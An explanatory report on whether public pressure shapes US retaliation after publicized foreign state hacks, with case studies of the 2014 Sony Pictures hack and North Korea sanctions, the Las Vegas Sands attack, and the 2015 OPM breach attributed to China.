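# Public pressure for retaliation after publicized state hacks of American targets

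## State hacks, attribution and the ways Washington can respond

A state hack is an intrusion into a computer system by a foreign government or people working on its behalf. The United States has responded to some hacks of American companies and agencies with sanctions, criminal charges or the expulsion of diplomats, but has not visibly responded to others. When a hack becomes public, members of Congress, commentators and sometimes the victims call on the president to retaliate by penalizing the state responsible. Whether those calls change the president's response depends partly on the kind of hack, who revealed it and which penalties were available.

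### Espionage, commercial theft and destructive attacks

American officials sort state hacks by the hackers' goal. Espionage is stealing information for a government's own use. The usual example is the theft, revealed in 2015, of files on more than 22 million people from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal personnel agency. Commercial theft is stealing trade secrets to benefit companies, and in 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with it. A destructive attack damages data or machines. In February 2014 hackers wiped hard drives and shut down servers at the Las Vegas Sands casino company, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Iran Blamed for Destructive Cyber Blitz on Sands Casino*. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, blamed Iran in his Senate testimony, *Worldwide Threat Assessment* (2015). He counted that attack and North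 Korea's attack on Sony Pictures nine months later as the first destructive cyberattacks by foreign states on American soil.

In July 2026, at least 12 U.S. states reported attacks on the industrial controllers of water and wastewater utilities. *Changing China's Cyber Calculus* (Segal and Ferren 2026) describes the attacks as part of a wave of operations by Iran-backed hackers. Operators in several states reportedly lost control of their systems, and water pressure fell.

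Washington responds most mildly to espionage because it does so much spying itself. "We too practice cyber espionage, and we're not bad at it," Clapper told senators in September 2015, according to CyberScoop's *Clapper not optimistic on China cyber deal*. He added that people in glass houses should not throw rocks. Michael Hayden, who had run both the National Security Agency and the CIA, called the OPM files a legitimate target and said he would have taken the Chinese equivalent without hesitation. *Deterring cyber-espionage requires a more intelligent US approach*, from the Dutch institute Clingendael, builds on Hayden's point, arguing that as long as Washington calls its own spying legitimate, it invites others to spy on it, and that penalizing them will look arbitrary to Beijing and probably provoke a similar penalty in return.

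The law offers little support for calls for a firmer response. International law does not expressly ban cyber espionage, as the Council on Foreign Relations noted after Russia's SolarWinds campaign. In *Not Illegal* (2022), the legal scholar Kristen Eichensehr observed that the United States denounced and sanctioned Russia over that campaign without calling it unlawful, and she thought this was correct.

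Spying is hard to separate from more serious attacks in practice. Hackers who break in to read files can often use the same access to delete them, and the victim has to guess which they intend. Officials cited this danger when they explained why SolarWinds warranted a response and OPM had not. Eichensehr, writing in Just Security's *SolarWinds*, pointed out that they listed several factors without saying which were necessary. That vagueness makes it easier for a president to treat a spying case as something worse, and for critics to demand it.

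### How a hack becomes public

Victims sometimes announce a hack themselves, though not always candidly. Las Vegas Sands said in February 2014 that unidentified hackers had stolen customer data, but it kept the scale of the destruction quiet until late that year. Security companies that investigate intrusions for clients also publish what they find. Attackers may publicize a hack on purpose. After Russian hackers took emails from the Democratic National Committee (DNC) in 2016, WikiLeaks published nearly 20,000 of them. Governments also disclose hacks voluntarily, as Singapore did in 2018 after intruders took 1.5 million medical records, including the prime minister's.

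Hacks also become public through leaks to the press. On 24 November 2026, a person familiar with the matter told reporters that hackers had breached an unclassified CIA system, according to the Associated Press' *An Unclassified CIA System Was Breached in a Cyberattack* (2026). The CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence confirmed the breach the same day, Starks (2026) reported in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, but nobody said who was responsible.

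How a hack becomes public determines how much choice the government has left. *Why Do Governments Reveal Cyber Intrusions?* (Baram, 2021) describes four options for a state that discovers it has been hacked. It can conceal the hack completely, admit the damage but blame something else, such as a malfunction, announce the hack without naming a culprit, or announce it and name one. Baram writes that a government may choose complete concealment to avoid an obligation to respond, or to keep public fear from influencing its decision. It loses that option when an outsider discloses the hack. Germany could not have hidden the phishing of its politicians before the 2021 election, because the security company FireEye had already written about the hackers in April.

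### Knowing about a hack and naming the culprit

Attribution is the judgement about who carried out a hack. For policy purposes, it becomes public only when a government states it on the record. Clapper said in 2015 that officials needed three kinds of evidence to link an attack to a country: where it came from, who was at the keyboard, and who had directed that person. TaoSecurity's *Attribution* (2015) quotes the list from a report on his testimony, where it explained why he would make no definite statement about OPM. The third kind is the hardest to establish, because a trail that ends at a computer in Shanghai does not show that anyone in Beijing gave an order.

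Governments officially attribute hacks after the news breaks, sometimes long after. Clapper confirmed Iran's attack on Sands a year after it happened. In June 2016, the security company CrowdStrike blamed Russian intelligence for the DNC hack, but the US government did not do so until 7 October. In *PNAS*, Edwards and colleagues (2017) called the delay surprising. Singapore never named anyone for the theft of its medical records, and Baram suggests that it wanted to protect its trade with China.

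A government may also know who carried out a hack but stay silent, because naming the culprit would reveal how it found out. Private investigators have less to protect. In *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution*, Eichensehr describes their findings as often faster and more detailed than official ones, and notes that they cover cases governments choose not to address. The public can therefore believe for months that it knows who is guilty while the government declines to comment. Demands for retaliation have time to build meanwhile, and officials have a reason, whether sincere or merely convenient, for not meeting them.

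Attributing a hack to a state also has legal effects. For example, a US charge of economic espionage requires a foreign government to be involved (Eichensehr 2020).

### The available responses

Public blame is the least demanding response. Rupp and Paulus (2023), in *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, treat a formal accusation as a political response separate from any punishment that follows. It can rally allies and help define what conduct is out of bounds. But a government that publicly accuses another, promises consequences and then does nothing looks weak, Monica Kaminska (2021) argues in *Restraint under conditions of uncertainty*. Frequent accusations can also do harm at home. One analyst, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Do States Publicly Attribute Cyber Intrusions?*, warns that they give the public a skewed picture of the conflict and may harden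 enmity towards particular states.

Indictment goes a step further. Prosecutors charge named hackers, often serving officers, and publish evidence against them. Neither Russia nor China extradites its citizens, so a trial is unlikely unless the accused travels to a country that extradites to the United States. In the meantime, the charge makes a detailed accusation public and limits where the accused can travel without risking arrest.

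In April 2015 President Obama created the Treasury's first sanctions programme aimed at hackers in general, with Executive Order 13694. It lets the Treasury secretary, after consulting the attorney general and the secretary of state, freeze the American assets of a designated person or organisation. Americans may then not deal with the target, and a designated individual may not enter the country. The Treasury does not have to give warning, because the target could move the money first.

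The original order, which the Federal Register published as *Blocking the Property of Certain Persons Engaging in Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2015), set two conditions. The hacking had to come from abroad and pose a "significant threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy. It also had to do one of four things: harm computers that support critical infrastructure, seriously compromise the services that such infrastructure provides, significantly disrupt a computer network, or take money, trade secrets or personal data "for commercial or competitive advantage or private financial gain". The order also covered companies that knowingly used stolen trade secrets. A foreign ministry that copied personnel files for its own spies fell outside the order because its purpose was not commercial.

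Later orders closed most of that gap. Obama added interference with democratic processes to the criteria in December 2016, according to a White House letter to Congress. Biden rewrote the criteria on 16 January 2025, four days before leaving office. His *Executive Order on Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation’s Cybersecurity* (White House, 2025) covers anyone who gains or tries to gain unauthorised access to an American computer, whatever the motive, if the result is likely to be a significant threat. Espionage alone can meet that test, so officials can no longer cite the wording as a reason not to sanction a spying agency. Trump kept the new criteria in June 2025 but limited them to foreign persons in *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2025).

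Martin and Inserra (2016) found in *Obama's Cyber Executive Order Remains Unused* that the Treasury had sanctioned nobody under the 2015 cyber sanctions order almost 15 months after Obama signed it. Presidents can also issue a new order aimed at one country, as Biden did for Russia in April 2021.

The Commerce Department can also put foreign organisations on the Entity List, which means they need a licence to receive American technology. This seriously affects a manufacturer that depends on American chips or software but has little effect on an intelligence service. Expelling diplomats affects intelligence services more, because some of those expelled are usually intelligence officers working under diplomatic cover. Obama expelled 35 Russians in December 2016. The other government often expels Americans in return.

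With a secret cyber operation, a government can send a message to the culprit without having to prove to anyone else who was responsible. The Clingendael article considered this the most likely American response to the OPM hack, but a dangerous one. For example, China's leaders would see an operation against their internet censorship as an attack on their hold on power. Urgent Communications' *Intelligence leaders outline challenges associated with responding to foreign cyberthreats* reports that American intelligence leaders thought other tools had usually done more to change adversaries' behaviour and that hacking back risked unintended consequences.

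In 2026, the Trump administration launched a programme that enlists private companies against cybercriminals abroad. Its official targets are criminals, but DiMolfetta (2026) points out in *The Russian hurdle in Trump’s new offensive cyber program* that criminal hackers in Russia are hard to tell from the state. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, defended the programme in September (Geller, 2026, *National cyber director defends private-sector hacking program, urges focus on security basics*).

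Finally, the government can repair the damage without visibly retaliating. Clapper described remediation as the main response to the OPM breach, according to C4ISRNET's *U.S. intelligence director questioned in Senate over responses to cyberattacks* (2017). Yet in September 2015 he told the House intelligence committee that muted responses to most cyberattacks had created a permissive environment, according to Dilanian's *Intelligence chief* (2015). He still counseled caution over OPM, which shows how much weight he gave the distinction between spying and other hacking.

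### What "public pressure" means, and how to test for it

Public pressure can come from at least four groups. Voters may be angry, or may say they are when polled. Members of Congress can hold hearings and pass laws. Senator John McCain, who chaired the Senate's armed services committee, answered Clapper's remark about glass houses by asking whether people should be able to "steal our stuff because we live in a glass house". The press can keep covering a story. The victim company can lobby for action, but it may prefer silence, as Las Vegas Sands apparently did. These groups may want different things, and a senator's demand for toughness is weak evidence of what voters want.

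Public pressure mattered only if the government would otherwise have responded differently, either in whether it retaliated or in how hard, how soon and how openly. This is difficult to establish because severe hacks cause both outrage and retaliation, so the two tend to appear together even if neither affects the other. Governments also choose which hacks to reveal, and have good reason to publicise those they have already decided to punish. Disclosures that the government did not control, through a leak, a victim or a security company, are therefore better evidence of the effect of public pressure than its own announcements.

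In 2014, Iran and North Korea carried out destructive attacks on two American companies, Sands and Sony respectively. The Sands attack was only partly public, while the Sony attack was a worldwide news story. Washington sanctioned North Korea within weeks of the Sony attack, whereas Edwards listed Iran's cyberattacks on the United States among those that had drawn no public retaliation. This fits the idea that publicity matters, but diplomacy may also explain the difference, because the United States was negotiating with Iran over its nuclear programme at the time and had far less to lose with North Korea.

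Better evidence would show what officials were planning before a story broke and what they planned a week later. Memoirs, interviews and testimony sometimes reveal this, though few officials will admit that headlines influenced them. Kaminska checked policymakers' public statements against her interviews for this reason. Her explanation of American restraint also competes with any theory of public pressure. She argues that the United States avoids costly retaliation because it fears blaming the wrong party or releasing malicious code that spreads beyond its target, so it settles for limited sanctions, indictments or nothing. If she is right, an outcry might produce a response without making it harsher. But her study leaves out espionage, so it covers only some of the hacks that have caused an outcry.

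Statistical evidence is scarce. *Strategic Publicity?*, Heajune Lee's 2021 honours thesis at Stanford, collected the US government's public attributions of hacks to foreign states from 2010 to 2020 and tested what explained their timing. Lee found no systematic effect from domestic politics or from earlier accusations by private companies. The habits of the agency making the attribution mattered more. That counts against the simplest version of the pressure theory, in which an angry public forces the government to name the state responsible. But the thesis concerns when officials assigned blame, and covers little of what they did next or of the hacks they never publicly attributed.

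Polls and experiments can measure whether people want retaliation, but that is only a necessary first step in the theory. The cases that would test it best are mostly secret. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, when attackers identify themselves privately to their victims, secrecy lets the victims give in without facing pressure to retaliate and keeps researchers from counting how often this happens. Any list of famous hacks also leaves out those that governments kept quiet, so outsiders can't tell whether governments responded to them more gently.

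## The Sony Pictures hack of 2014 and the sanctions on North Korea

The hackers who broke into Sony Pictures Entertainment, the Hollywood studio owned by Japan's Sony Corporation, published what they stole, so the U.S. government could not keep the attack secret. In December 2014 President Obama publicly blamed North Korea, the first time an American president had named the state behind a cyberattack. Two weeks later he imposed sanctions. Public attention was intense throughout, but it is harder to tell whether it changed his response. The attack on Las Vegas Sands earlier that year is a rough comparison because it stayed largely out of the news for ten months.

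### The film, the attack and the leaks

The dispute began with *The Interview*, a comedy in which the CIA recruits a talk-show host and his producer to assassinate North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un. Sony posted the first trailer on 11 June 2014. Later that month North Korea's ambassador to the United Nations wrote to the secretary-general that distributing the film would be terrorism and an act of war. In July Pyongyang asked Washington to block the release, according to Haggard and Lindsay's *North Korea and the Sony Hack* (2015). The head of Sony Corporation in Tokyo was also worried and wanted Kim's death scene softened. The edits pushed the release back from October to Christmas Day.

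The FBI later found that the hackers had entered Sony Pictures' network by September, using phishing emails and fake websites to collect employees' passwords. On 21 November executives received a vague email demanding money. On 24 November employees arrived to find a skeleton on their screens and a message from a group calling itself the Guardians of Peace. The hackers had also deleted the information that computers need to start up, which disabled about 3,000 computers and hundreds of servers, according to DeSimone and Horton's *Sony's Nightmare Before Christmas* (2017), a case study from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. Sony took its network offline, got old BlackBerry phones out of storage and went back to paper cheques.

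Over the next weeks the hackers released unfinished films and scripts, Social Security numbers, medical records and executives' emails. They claimed to have taken 100 terabytes of data but eventually released about 200 gigabytes. Haggard and Lindsay observe that publishing it in batches kept the story in the news. DeSimone and Horton suspect that the public cared less about national security than about the celebrity gossip in the emails.

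At first the hackers' messages did not mention *The Interview* or North Korea. The hackers did not demand that Sony withdraw the film until 8 December, two weeks after the attack. By then the press had suggested the connection, as the security writer Bruce Schneier pointed out in *Reacting to the Sony Hack*.

### From a company's problem to a presidential promise

The government said little in public for the first three weeks. By the first week of December, private security companies were linking the attack to North Korea because it resembled a 2013 attack on South Korean banks and broadcasters. On 9 December, Joseph Demarest, who ran the FBI's cyber division, said the bureau had made "no attribution to North Korea at this point", as the national-security law site Lawfare noted.

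On 16 December the hackers threatened cinemas that planned to show the film and told people to remember 11 September 2001. The Department of Homeland Security quickly said it knew of no active plot. The five largest cinema chains in North America dropped the film within 24 hours anyway, and on 17 December Sony cancelled the release.

On 19 December the FBI announced that the North Korean government was responsible. Hours later Obama confirmed it at his year-end press conference (*Remarks by the President in Year-End Press Conference*, 2014). He said the United States would "respond proportionally", at a place and time of its choosing, and refused to give details. He also said that Sony had made a mistake and that no foreign dictator should be able to impose censorship in America. He asked Congress to pass a law his administration already wanted on sharing information about cyber threats.

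North Korea's mission to the United Nations denied involvement the same day, according to RFE/RL's *Obama vows response to North Korea over Sony hack* (2014). Pyongyang then proposed a joint investigation, which Washington rejected. Sony changed its mind within days and released the film online on 24 December with the help of Google and Microsoft. About 300 independent cinemas showed it on Christmas Day, and it took in roughly $15 million online in its first four days.

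This sequence only loosely fits the idea that publicity forced a response. The government made no official accusation during three weeks of heavy coverage, then made one within three days of the threat to cinemas. That threat made the incident more serious as well as increasing coverage. The FBI may also have needed the time to finish its investigation.

### Doubts about the evidence

In a statement that the U.S. Department of Justice published as *Update in Sony Investigation*, the FBI gave three reasons for concluding that North Korea was responsible. The malware shared code, encryption methods and deletion methods with malware that the bureau knew North Koreans had written. Internet addresses written into the malware had exchanged traffic with known North Korean addresses. The hackers' tools also resembled those used in the 2013 attack on South Korea. The FBI said it had to withhold other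 evidence to protect its sources and methods.

Many security specialists found this unconvincing. Some said that such tools were widely available and that a hacker could fake almost anything online. Schneier thought the hackers might be North Korean nationalists acting without orders, or someone with a grudge against Sony. The security company Norse told investigators that a person who had left Sony in May was involved. One consultant compared the episode to the Bush administration's claims about Iraqi weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. sanctions on North Korea suggest prospect of further retaliation*.

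Officials replied that the doubters had not seen the classified intelligence. According to Divergent Options' *Assessment of the North Korean Cyberattack on Sony Pictures* (2018), James Comey, the FBI director, said on 7 January 2015 that the hackers had sometimes failed to hide where they were connecting from, which exposed IP addresses that only North Korea used. A day later Admiral Mike Rogers, the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), said that his agency had examined the malware and compared it with the group's earlier activity. The *New York Times* then reported that the NSA had been inside North Korean networks before the attack. Schneier wrote in September 2015 that he now believed North Korea was responsible.

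Obama imposed the sanctions before Comey and Rogers spoke, while sceptics still doubted that North Korea was responsible. Kevin Mandia, whose company Sony had hired to investigate, later said that the president's statement had turned the question from whether North Korea did it to whether people believed the president. Once Obama had put his credibility behind the accusation, doing nothing would have been awkward, whatever the specialists thought.

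### Executive Order 13687

Obama signed Executive Order 13687 on 2 January 2015, citing North Korea's "destructive, coercive cyber-related actions", its violations of UN resolutions and its human rights abuses (Federal Register, *Executive Order 13687*, 2015). The order lets the Treasury freeze the American assets of any North Korean government or ruling-party body, any official of either, and anyone who materially helps them. It also bars those people from entering the United States.

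None of the sanctions criteria mentions hacking, so officials could sanction a North Korean diplomat or arms dealer because of their job, without proving that they took part in the attack on Sony. Obama's general order on hackers, issued three months later, did require the Treasury to tie each target to harmful cyber activity.

The Treasury named three organisations and ten people on the day of the signing. The organisations were the Reconnaissance General Bureau, North Korea's main intelligence agency; the Korea Mining Development Trading Corporation (KOMID), the country's main arms exporter; and Korea Tangun Trading Corporation, which buys technology for weapons. All three were already under US sanctions. OFAC's *Imposition of Sanctions Pursuant to Executive Order 13687 on January 2, 2015* (2015), a notice from the Treasury's sanctions office, lists them under older programmes as well as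 the new order. The ten people were newly sanctioned. Seven worked for KOMID in places such as Iran, Syria, Russia and Namibia. An eighth represented a company whose name the notice also lists as an alias of Tangun, and the notice gives no employer for the other two.

The administration did not accuse anyone on the sanctions list of hacking Sony. An administration official said that the three organisations had "no direct involvement" and that the aim was to pressure the North Korean government, according to SecurityWeek's *US Slaps Sanctions on North Korea After Sony Hack*. A senior official said the same of the individuals, as Miller (2015) reported in *U.S. sanctions North Korea over Sony hack*. Yet the law firm Reed Smith (2015) told clients that many of North Korea's major cyber operations ran through the Reconnaissance General Bureau, one of the three organisations. The official may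 have meant only that the U.S. government could not, or would not, tie the bureau to this particular attack.

Experts expected the sanctions to have little effect. Most of the available sanctions were already in place, and Haggard and Lindsay called the new ones largely symbolic. Brookings' *Terabyte Terror Bites Sony* had warned that North Korea's hackers would be hard to reach with sanctions because they often worked from other countries. Victor Cha, who had advised President George W. Bush on North Korea, was more positive. He pointed out that the government had for the first time cited human rights abuses as grounds for sanctioning North Korea, and that targeting the regime's financial agents abroad could help cut off its money.

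The order was broad enough for the Treasury to go much further, but the Treasury was slow to do so. In December 2015 it sanctioned ten more North Korean targets under older orders. One Free Korea's *Treasury plays catch-up on North Korea sanctions, designates 10 proliferators & shippers* (2015), a post on a blog that favours tougher sanctions, describes the choice as puzzling and suggests that officials may have begun preparing those cases before Obama signed the new order.

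The White House described the sanctions as "the first aspect of our response" in its *Statement by the Press Secretary on the Executive Order* (2015). The next public measure against the people behind the attack came in 2018.

### North Korea's internet outage

A second response may have happened in secret. Around 22 December 2014, three days after Obama's promise, North Korea lost its connection to the internet. The country had only 1,024 internet addresses, so an attacker could have cut it off without great resources.

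North Korea blamed the United States for the outage, and American officials gave reporters different answers. On 2 January one declined to comment on whether the government had been involved, Dwyer (2015) reported in *President Obama Sanctions North Korea After Sony Cyberattack*. The same day officials suggested to other reporters that North Korea had caused the outage itself. Israel Defense's *Is the Sony Hack the Dawn of Cyber Deterrence?* says that Washington denied any part in it. In March 2015 Bloomberg reported that a member of Congress had called the outage a response to the Sony hack. Haggard and Lindsay, who cite that report, thought private hackers might well have caused it.

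The cause remains unknown. If the United States was responsible, its retaliation was quicker and more disruptive than the sanctions suggest, but officials chose a form that the American public could not confirm and that would not satisfy voters who wanted to see a response. The sanctions would then have been the public part of the response.

### Who was demanding a response

Sony did not lead the calls for retaliation. It made guarded statements, called in the FBI within hours and hired investigators. Much of the anger in Hollywood was at Sony and the cinemas for giving in. People's Pundit Daily reported that the film-maker Judd Apatow called the cancellation "disgraceful".

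In Congress, the complaint was that states faced no consequences for hacking, and Representative Patrick Meehan said on 19 December that this had emboldened them. Inserra's *Washington Must Respond to North Korean Cyber Bullying and Threats of Terror*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued that attacks would become more common without a firm response. Obama told CNN that the hack was an act of "cybervandalism", not war. Senator John McCain replied on the same programme on 21 December that it was a new form of warfare. Schneier thought the war talk was foolish, since the United States had not gone to war over earlier hacks.

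Neither Meehan's statement nor McCain's can explain Obama's promise to respond, since one came the same day as the promise and the other two days later. They might have affected how harsh the response was, but there is little sign of that, since the sanctions suited an act of costly vandalism far better than an act of war.

The free-speech issue probably mattered more. Haggard and Lindsay note that before 2014 Washington had generally handled foreign intrusions into companies as criminal investigations. They argue that North Korea made some response almost inevitable when it tried to stop Americans from seeing a film, which turned a technical intrusion into a First Amendment question and created public pressure to act. They give equal weight to the threats of violence, and add that North Korea underestimated how well American agencies could trace the attack. A president might have responded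 to a foreign threat of another 11 September even if few people had heard about it.

Rogers gave the most direct official account of how publicity affected the decision. In February 2015 he explained that because so many people knew about the attack, doing nothing would have encouraged others to try the same. The government therefore had to acknowledge the attack, name the culprit and talk about penalties. He also said that "the entire world was watching" how the United States would respond. He worried about the lesson foreign governments would draw and did not mention angry voters, so publicity could push a president to retaliate even if no American demanded it. But Rogers was explaining the decision after the fact, and officials would rather cite deterrence than admit that news coverage had influenced them.

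The White House was treating the hack as urgent. A news analysis that Strategic Study India reposted as *Countering Cyber Attacks Without a Playbook* (2014) described back-to-back strategy sessions in the Situation Room that December. What officials proposed there before and after the threat to cinemas would be much better evidence than their public statements.

### The comparison with Las Vegas Sands

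In October 2013 Sheldon Adelson, the chief executive and largest shareholder of Las Vegas Sands, talked at Yeshiva University in New York about detonating a nuclear bomb in Iran. The following February hackers wiped thousands of his company's servers, according to Reuters' *Las Vegas Sands' network hit by destructive malware in Feb* (2014). The attack sounded at the time like an ordinary break-in because Sands admitted only to a theft of customer data, according to Hartford Business Journal's *Iran hacked a U.S. casino, U.S. says*.

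On 11 December 2014, during the Sony affair, Bloomberg Businessweek revealed the destructive hack of Las Vegas Sands. Washington's public response came the following February and was little more than Director of National Intelligence James Clapper naming Iran before the Senate. The blog emptywheel pointed out in *Why Didn't the Government Make a Bigger Deal About Iranians Hacking Sheldon* (2015) that he was more careful in his written testimony, where he said only that "Iranian actors have been implicated". The government announced no sanctions or charges over the attack.

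In both attacks, hackers linked to a hostile government destroyed data at an American company because of something the company or its owner had said. The Department of Homeland Security counts both film studios and casinos as critical infrastructure, so the victims' legal status does not explain the difference in response. The official explanation does not account for it either. A senior official told reporters in January 2015 that the Sony attack "clearly crossed a threshold" because hackers had moved from defacing websites to destroying data and trying to coerce people, but the hackers at Sands had already destroyed data nine months before the Sony attack.

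Besides the obvious one, publicity, at least four differences remain, and the most serious is diplomatic. Iran had signed an interim nuclear agreement with the United States and other powers on 24 November 2013, less than three months before the Sands attack. In January 2014 Clapper reported that Iran's need for economic relief had led it to make concessions (*Worldwide Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*). When he named Iran as the attacker in February 2015, he told senators that its supreme leader had still not decided whether to accept a full deal (*Opening Statement to Worldwide Threat Assessment Hearing*). New sanctions could have wrecked the talks. The Obama administration had no comparable talks with North Korea to protect.

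The public evidence against Iran's government was also weaker. The investigators Sands had hired blamed hacker activists, and no official contradicted them until Clapper did. North Korea's hackers were trying to stop a film from coming out, so Washington could still do something about it, whereas Iran's were punishing a remark that Adelson had already made. Adelson was also a less appealing victim. emptywheel suggested that defending Hollywood was easier than defending a casino billionaire, especially if defending him meant reminding people of what he had said about bombing Iran.

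The pair therefore cannot isolate the effect of publicity, but it does show that news coverage alone was not enough, because the Sands story became public in December 2014 and nothing followed for more than two months. By then the attack was ten months old, and hardly anyone took up the cause. emptywheel was surprised that even Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, who addressed Congress about Iran in March 2015, had not made an issue of it. Sands declined to comment after Clapper's testimony, but told investors the next day that hackers might have destroyed some company data.

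### Charges, and what the hackers did next

Almost four years passed before the government penalized anyone it accused of carrying out the Sony attack. On 6 September 2018 prosecutors unsealed a complaint against Park Jin Hyok, a programmer who had worked for Chosun Expo, a North Korean front company. They alleged that he belonged to a government hacking team and that Chosun Expo was affiliated with a unit of North Korean military intelligence, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*. The Treasury sanctioned Park and the company the same day, under Executive Order 13722 rather than the January 2015 order. In February 2021 prosecutors announced a wider indictment of Park and two other men. They described all three as members of the Reconnaissance General Bureau, which officials had cleared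 in 2015 of direct involvement.

Park was probably in North Korea, according to AP's *North Korean programmer charged in Sony hack, WannaCry attack* (2018), so a trial was unlikely. The timing suggests public anger had little to do with the charges, because the Sony story had faded long before. Prosecutors had filed the complaint under seal on 8 June 2018, four days before President Trump met Kim Jong Un in Singapore. They may have kept it secret for ordinary legal reasons, but publishing it that week would have embarrassed the president.

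The complaint also shows that the 2015 response did little to deter North Korea's hackers in general. In February 2016 they stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank by sending fraudulent transfer requests to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Over the next two years they sent malicious emails to American defence contractors, including Lockheed Martin. Prosecutors linked the same group to WannaCry, a program that locked hundreds of thousands of computers worldwide in May 2017 and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. They said the group had tried to steal at least $1 billion in total from banks between 2015 and 2018. In February 2025 the FBI blamed North Korea for taking about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit.

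The United States may at least have deterred attacks meant to silence American companies. The Sony hackers stopped on 18 December 2014. Haggard and Lindsay think the hackers may have feared American retaliation, or may have already done all they meant to do. The second explanation fits the date better, because Sony had cancelled the film's release the day before and Obama did not speak until the day after. But the first explanation better accounts for why the hackers did not resume their threats or leaks when Sony released the film after all.

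In the same week that Sony cancelled *The Interview*, the production company New Regency also dropped a film that North Korea might have objected to, a planned thriller set in the country that was to star Steve Carell.

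## The OPM breach of 2015 and the decision not to punish China openly

Five months after President Obama sanctioned North Korea over the Sony hack, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) announced that hackers had stolen federal employees' files. Officials soon believed that China was responsible, and the theft threatened national security far more than anything the Sony hackers leaked. Yet the Obama administration never formally accused China or announced a penalty. Its officials spent the summer of 2015 arguing about how to respond, and much of the argument became public because some of them talked to reporters.

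### What the hackers took

The press had already reported in July 2014 that Chinese hackers had broken into OPM's network that March, apparently looking for the files of people who had applied for top-secret clearances. One senior official said the trail led to China but that it was not clear whether the hackers worked for its government. The Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith included the story in a long list of suspected Chinese intrusions in Lawfare's *Disconcerting U.S. Cyber Deterrence Troubles Continue*.

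In April 2015 OPM detected another intrusion. It announced on 4 June that hackers had taken the personnel records of about 4.2 million current and former federal employees, including their home addresses and Social Security numbers. By then investigators had found a worse theft, from the databases that hold the government's background investigations of people who apply for security clearances and many federal jobs.

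On 9 July OPM said the hackers had taken the background records of 21.5 million people. According to OPM's *Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025), 19.7 million had applied for an investigation, and the other 1.8 million were mostly applicants' spouses and partners. Applicants for clearances list their foreign contacts, previous jobs and past drug use, and some files include what investigators learned in interviews. The hackers also took the usernames and passwords that applicants had used to fill in the forms.

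The two thefts affected about 22.1 million people. eWeek's *OPM Admits Breach Had Wider Reach* gave a total of 25.7 million records, but about 3.6 million people were in both sets of files, according to Defense One's *Second OPM Hack Stole Data of 21.5M People, Including Biometric* (2015).

OPM also raised its count of stolen fingerprints, which it had put at 1.1 million in July. On 23 September, the day before China's president, Xi Jinping, began a state visit to Washington, OPM (2015) increased the figure to 5.6 million because analysts had found archived records they had not previously examined. The agency said criminals or spies could do little with the prints for now, but that this might change as technology improved.

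A foreign intelligence service could use the files to learn who held American secrets and who might be open to blackmail or recruitment. The CIA reportedly recalled officers from abroad because of the danger, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Bolton Hits Chinese for Hack of OPM Records*.

### Officials name a suspect, then go quiet

Anonymous officials told reporters in early June that they suspected hackers in China. On 25 June Clapper, the director of national intelligence, called China the "leading suspect" at an intelligence conference in Washington (Garamone 2015, *OPM computer attack highlights bigger issue*). He was the first administration official to name a suspect in public, according to Federal News Network's *U.S. intelligence chief calls China ‘leading suspect’ in OPM breach*. He also said that "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did", and that he did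 not think American spies would have hesitated given the same chance.

Clapper made the remark in answer to a question, and it was not a formal attribution. Admiral Rogers, the head of the NSA, had avoided singling out China at the same conference, according to WGBH (2015). Clapper's office confirmed the remark but added that the investigation was continuing, and the White House spokesman would not discuss suspects. Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. intelligence chief* reported that a spokesman for China's foreign ministry called it "absurd logic" to blame a country while still investigating.

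In July officials told the Washington Post that the administration had decided not to blame China publicly, though they had little doubt about who was responsible. The evidence probably included intercepted communications of foreign officials, and the White House did not want to reveal even in broad terms how it had reached its conclusion, according to *US avoids blaming China in data theft seen as fair game*, SBS's reprint of the Post's story. One official said the benefit of naming China did not outweigh the likely loss of intelligence. After the Sony hack, many specialists had found the part of its evidence that the FBI published unconvincing. To make a persuasive case against China, the government might have had to disclose much more.

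The Post also reported that the administration appeared not to have retaliated directly or tried to corrupt or destroy the stolen data. Officials told the paper that sanctions were still possible. One suggested that the government could sanction China without mentioning OPM, then tell Beijing privately that the breach was part of the reason. That would have protected intelligence sources, but the government would have struggled to justify the sanctions to Americans without publicly saying who was behind the breach.

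### A decision to retaliate, without a plan

On 31 July David Sanger's *US decides to retaliate against China's hacking*, in the *New York Times*, reported that the administration had decided it must retaliate after all. According to the article, officials had concluded that the hack was too vast for the usual ways of handling espionage, but they could not agree on a response that would not set off an escalating conflict. The news came from anonymous officials under strict instructions not to name China in public, though the next day the Washington Times (2015) described the decision as an announcement.

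The Washington Times also said that Obama was under "enormous pressure" to respond. Adam Schiff, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, had argued soon after the first disclosure that better defences were not enough and "there also has to be a deterrent". Officials themselves talked about foreign governments. One said the administration needed to be more public about its responses, partly as a deterrent. A senior intelligence official said the size of the operation had changed its nature. Clapper and Rogers warned that the attacks would get worse if the attackers faced no consequences.

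None of this shows that voters or Congress changed the president's mind, though the leak is more suggestive of public pressure. The Post's story had made the administration look passive, and within days officials leaked that Obama would act. The leak showed resolve to critics at home without committing him to a particular response. Officials may also have hoped that China would take it as a warning.

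Officials considered options ranging from a diplomatic protest to a cyber operation, and each had a drawback. Sanctions like those on North Korea would have invited China to penalize American companies that did business there. The Justice Department explored criminal charges, but one security official asked whether China would then start to "indict NSA guys". The government could have expelled known Chinese agents, though Sanger's sources regarded this as largely symbolic.

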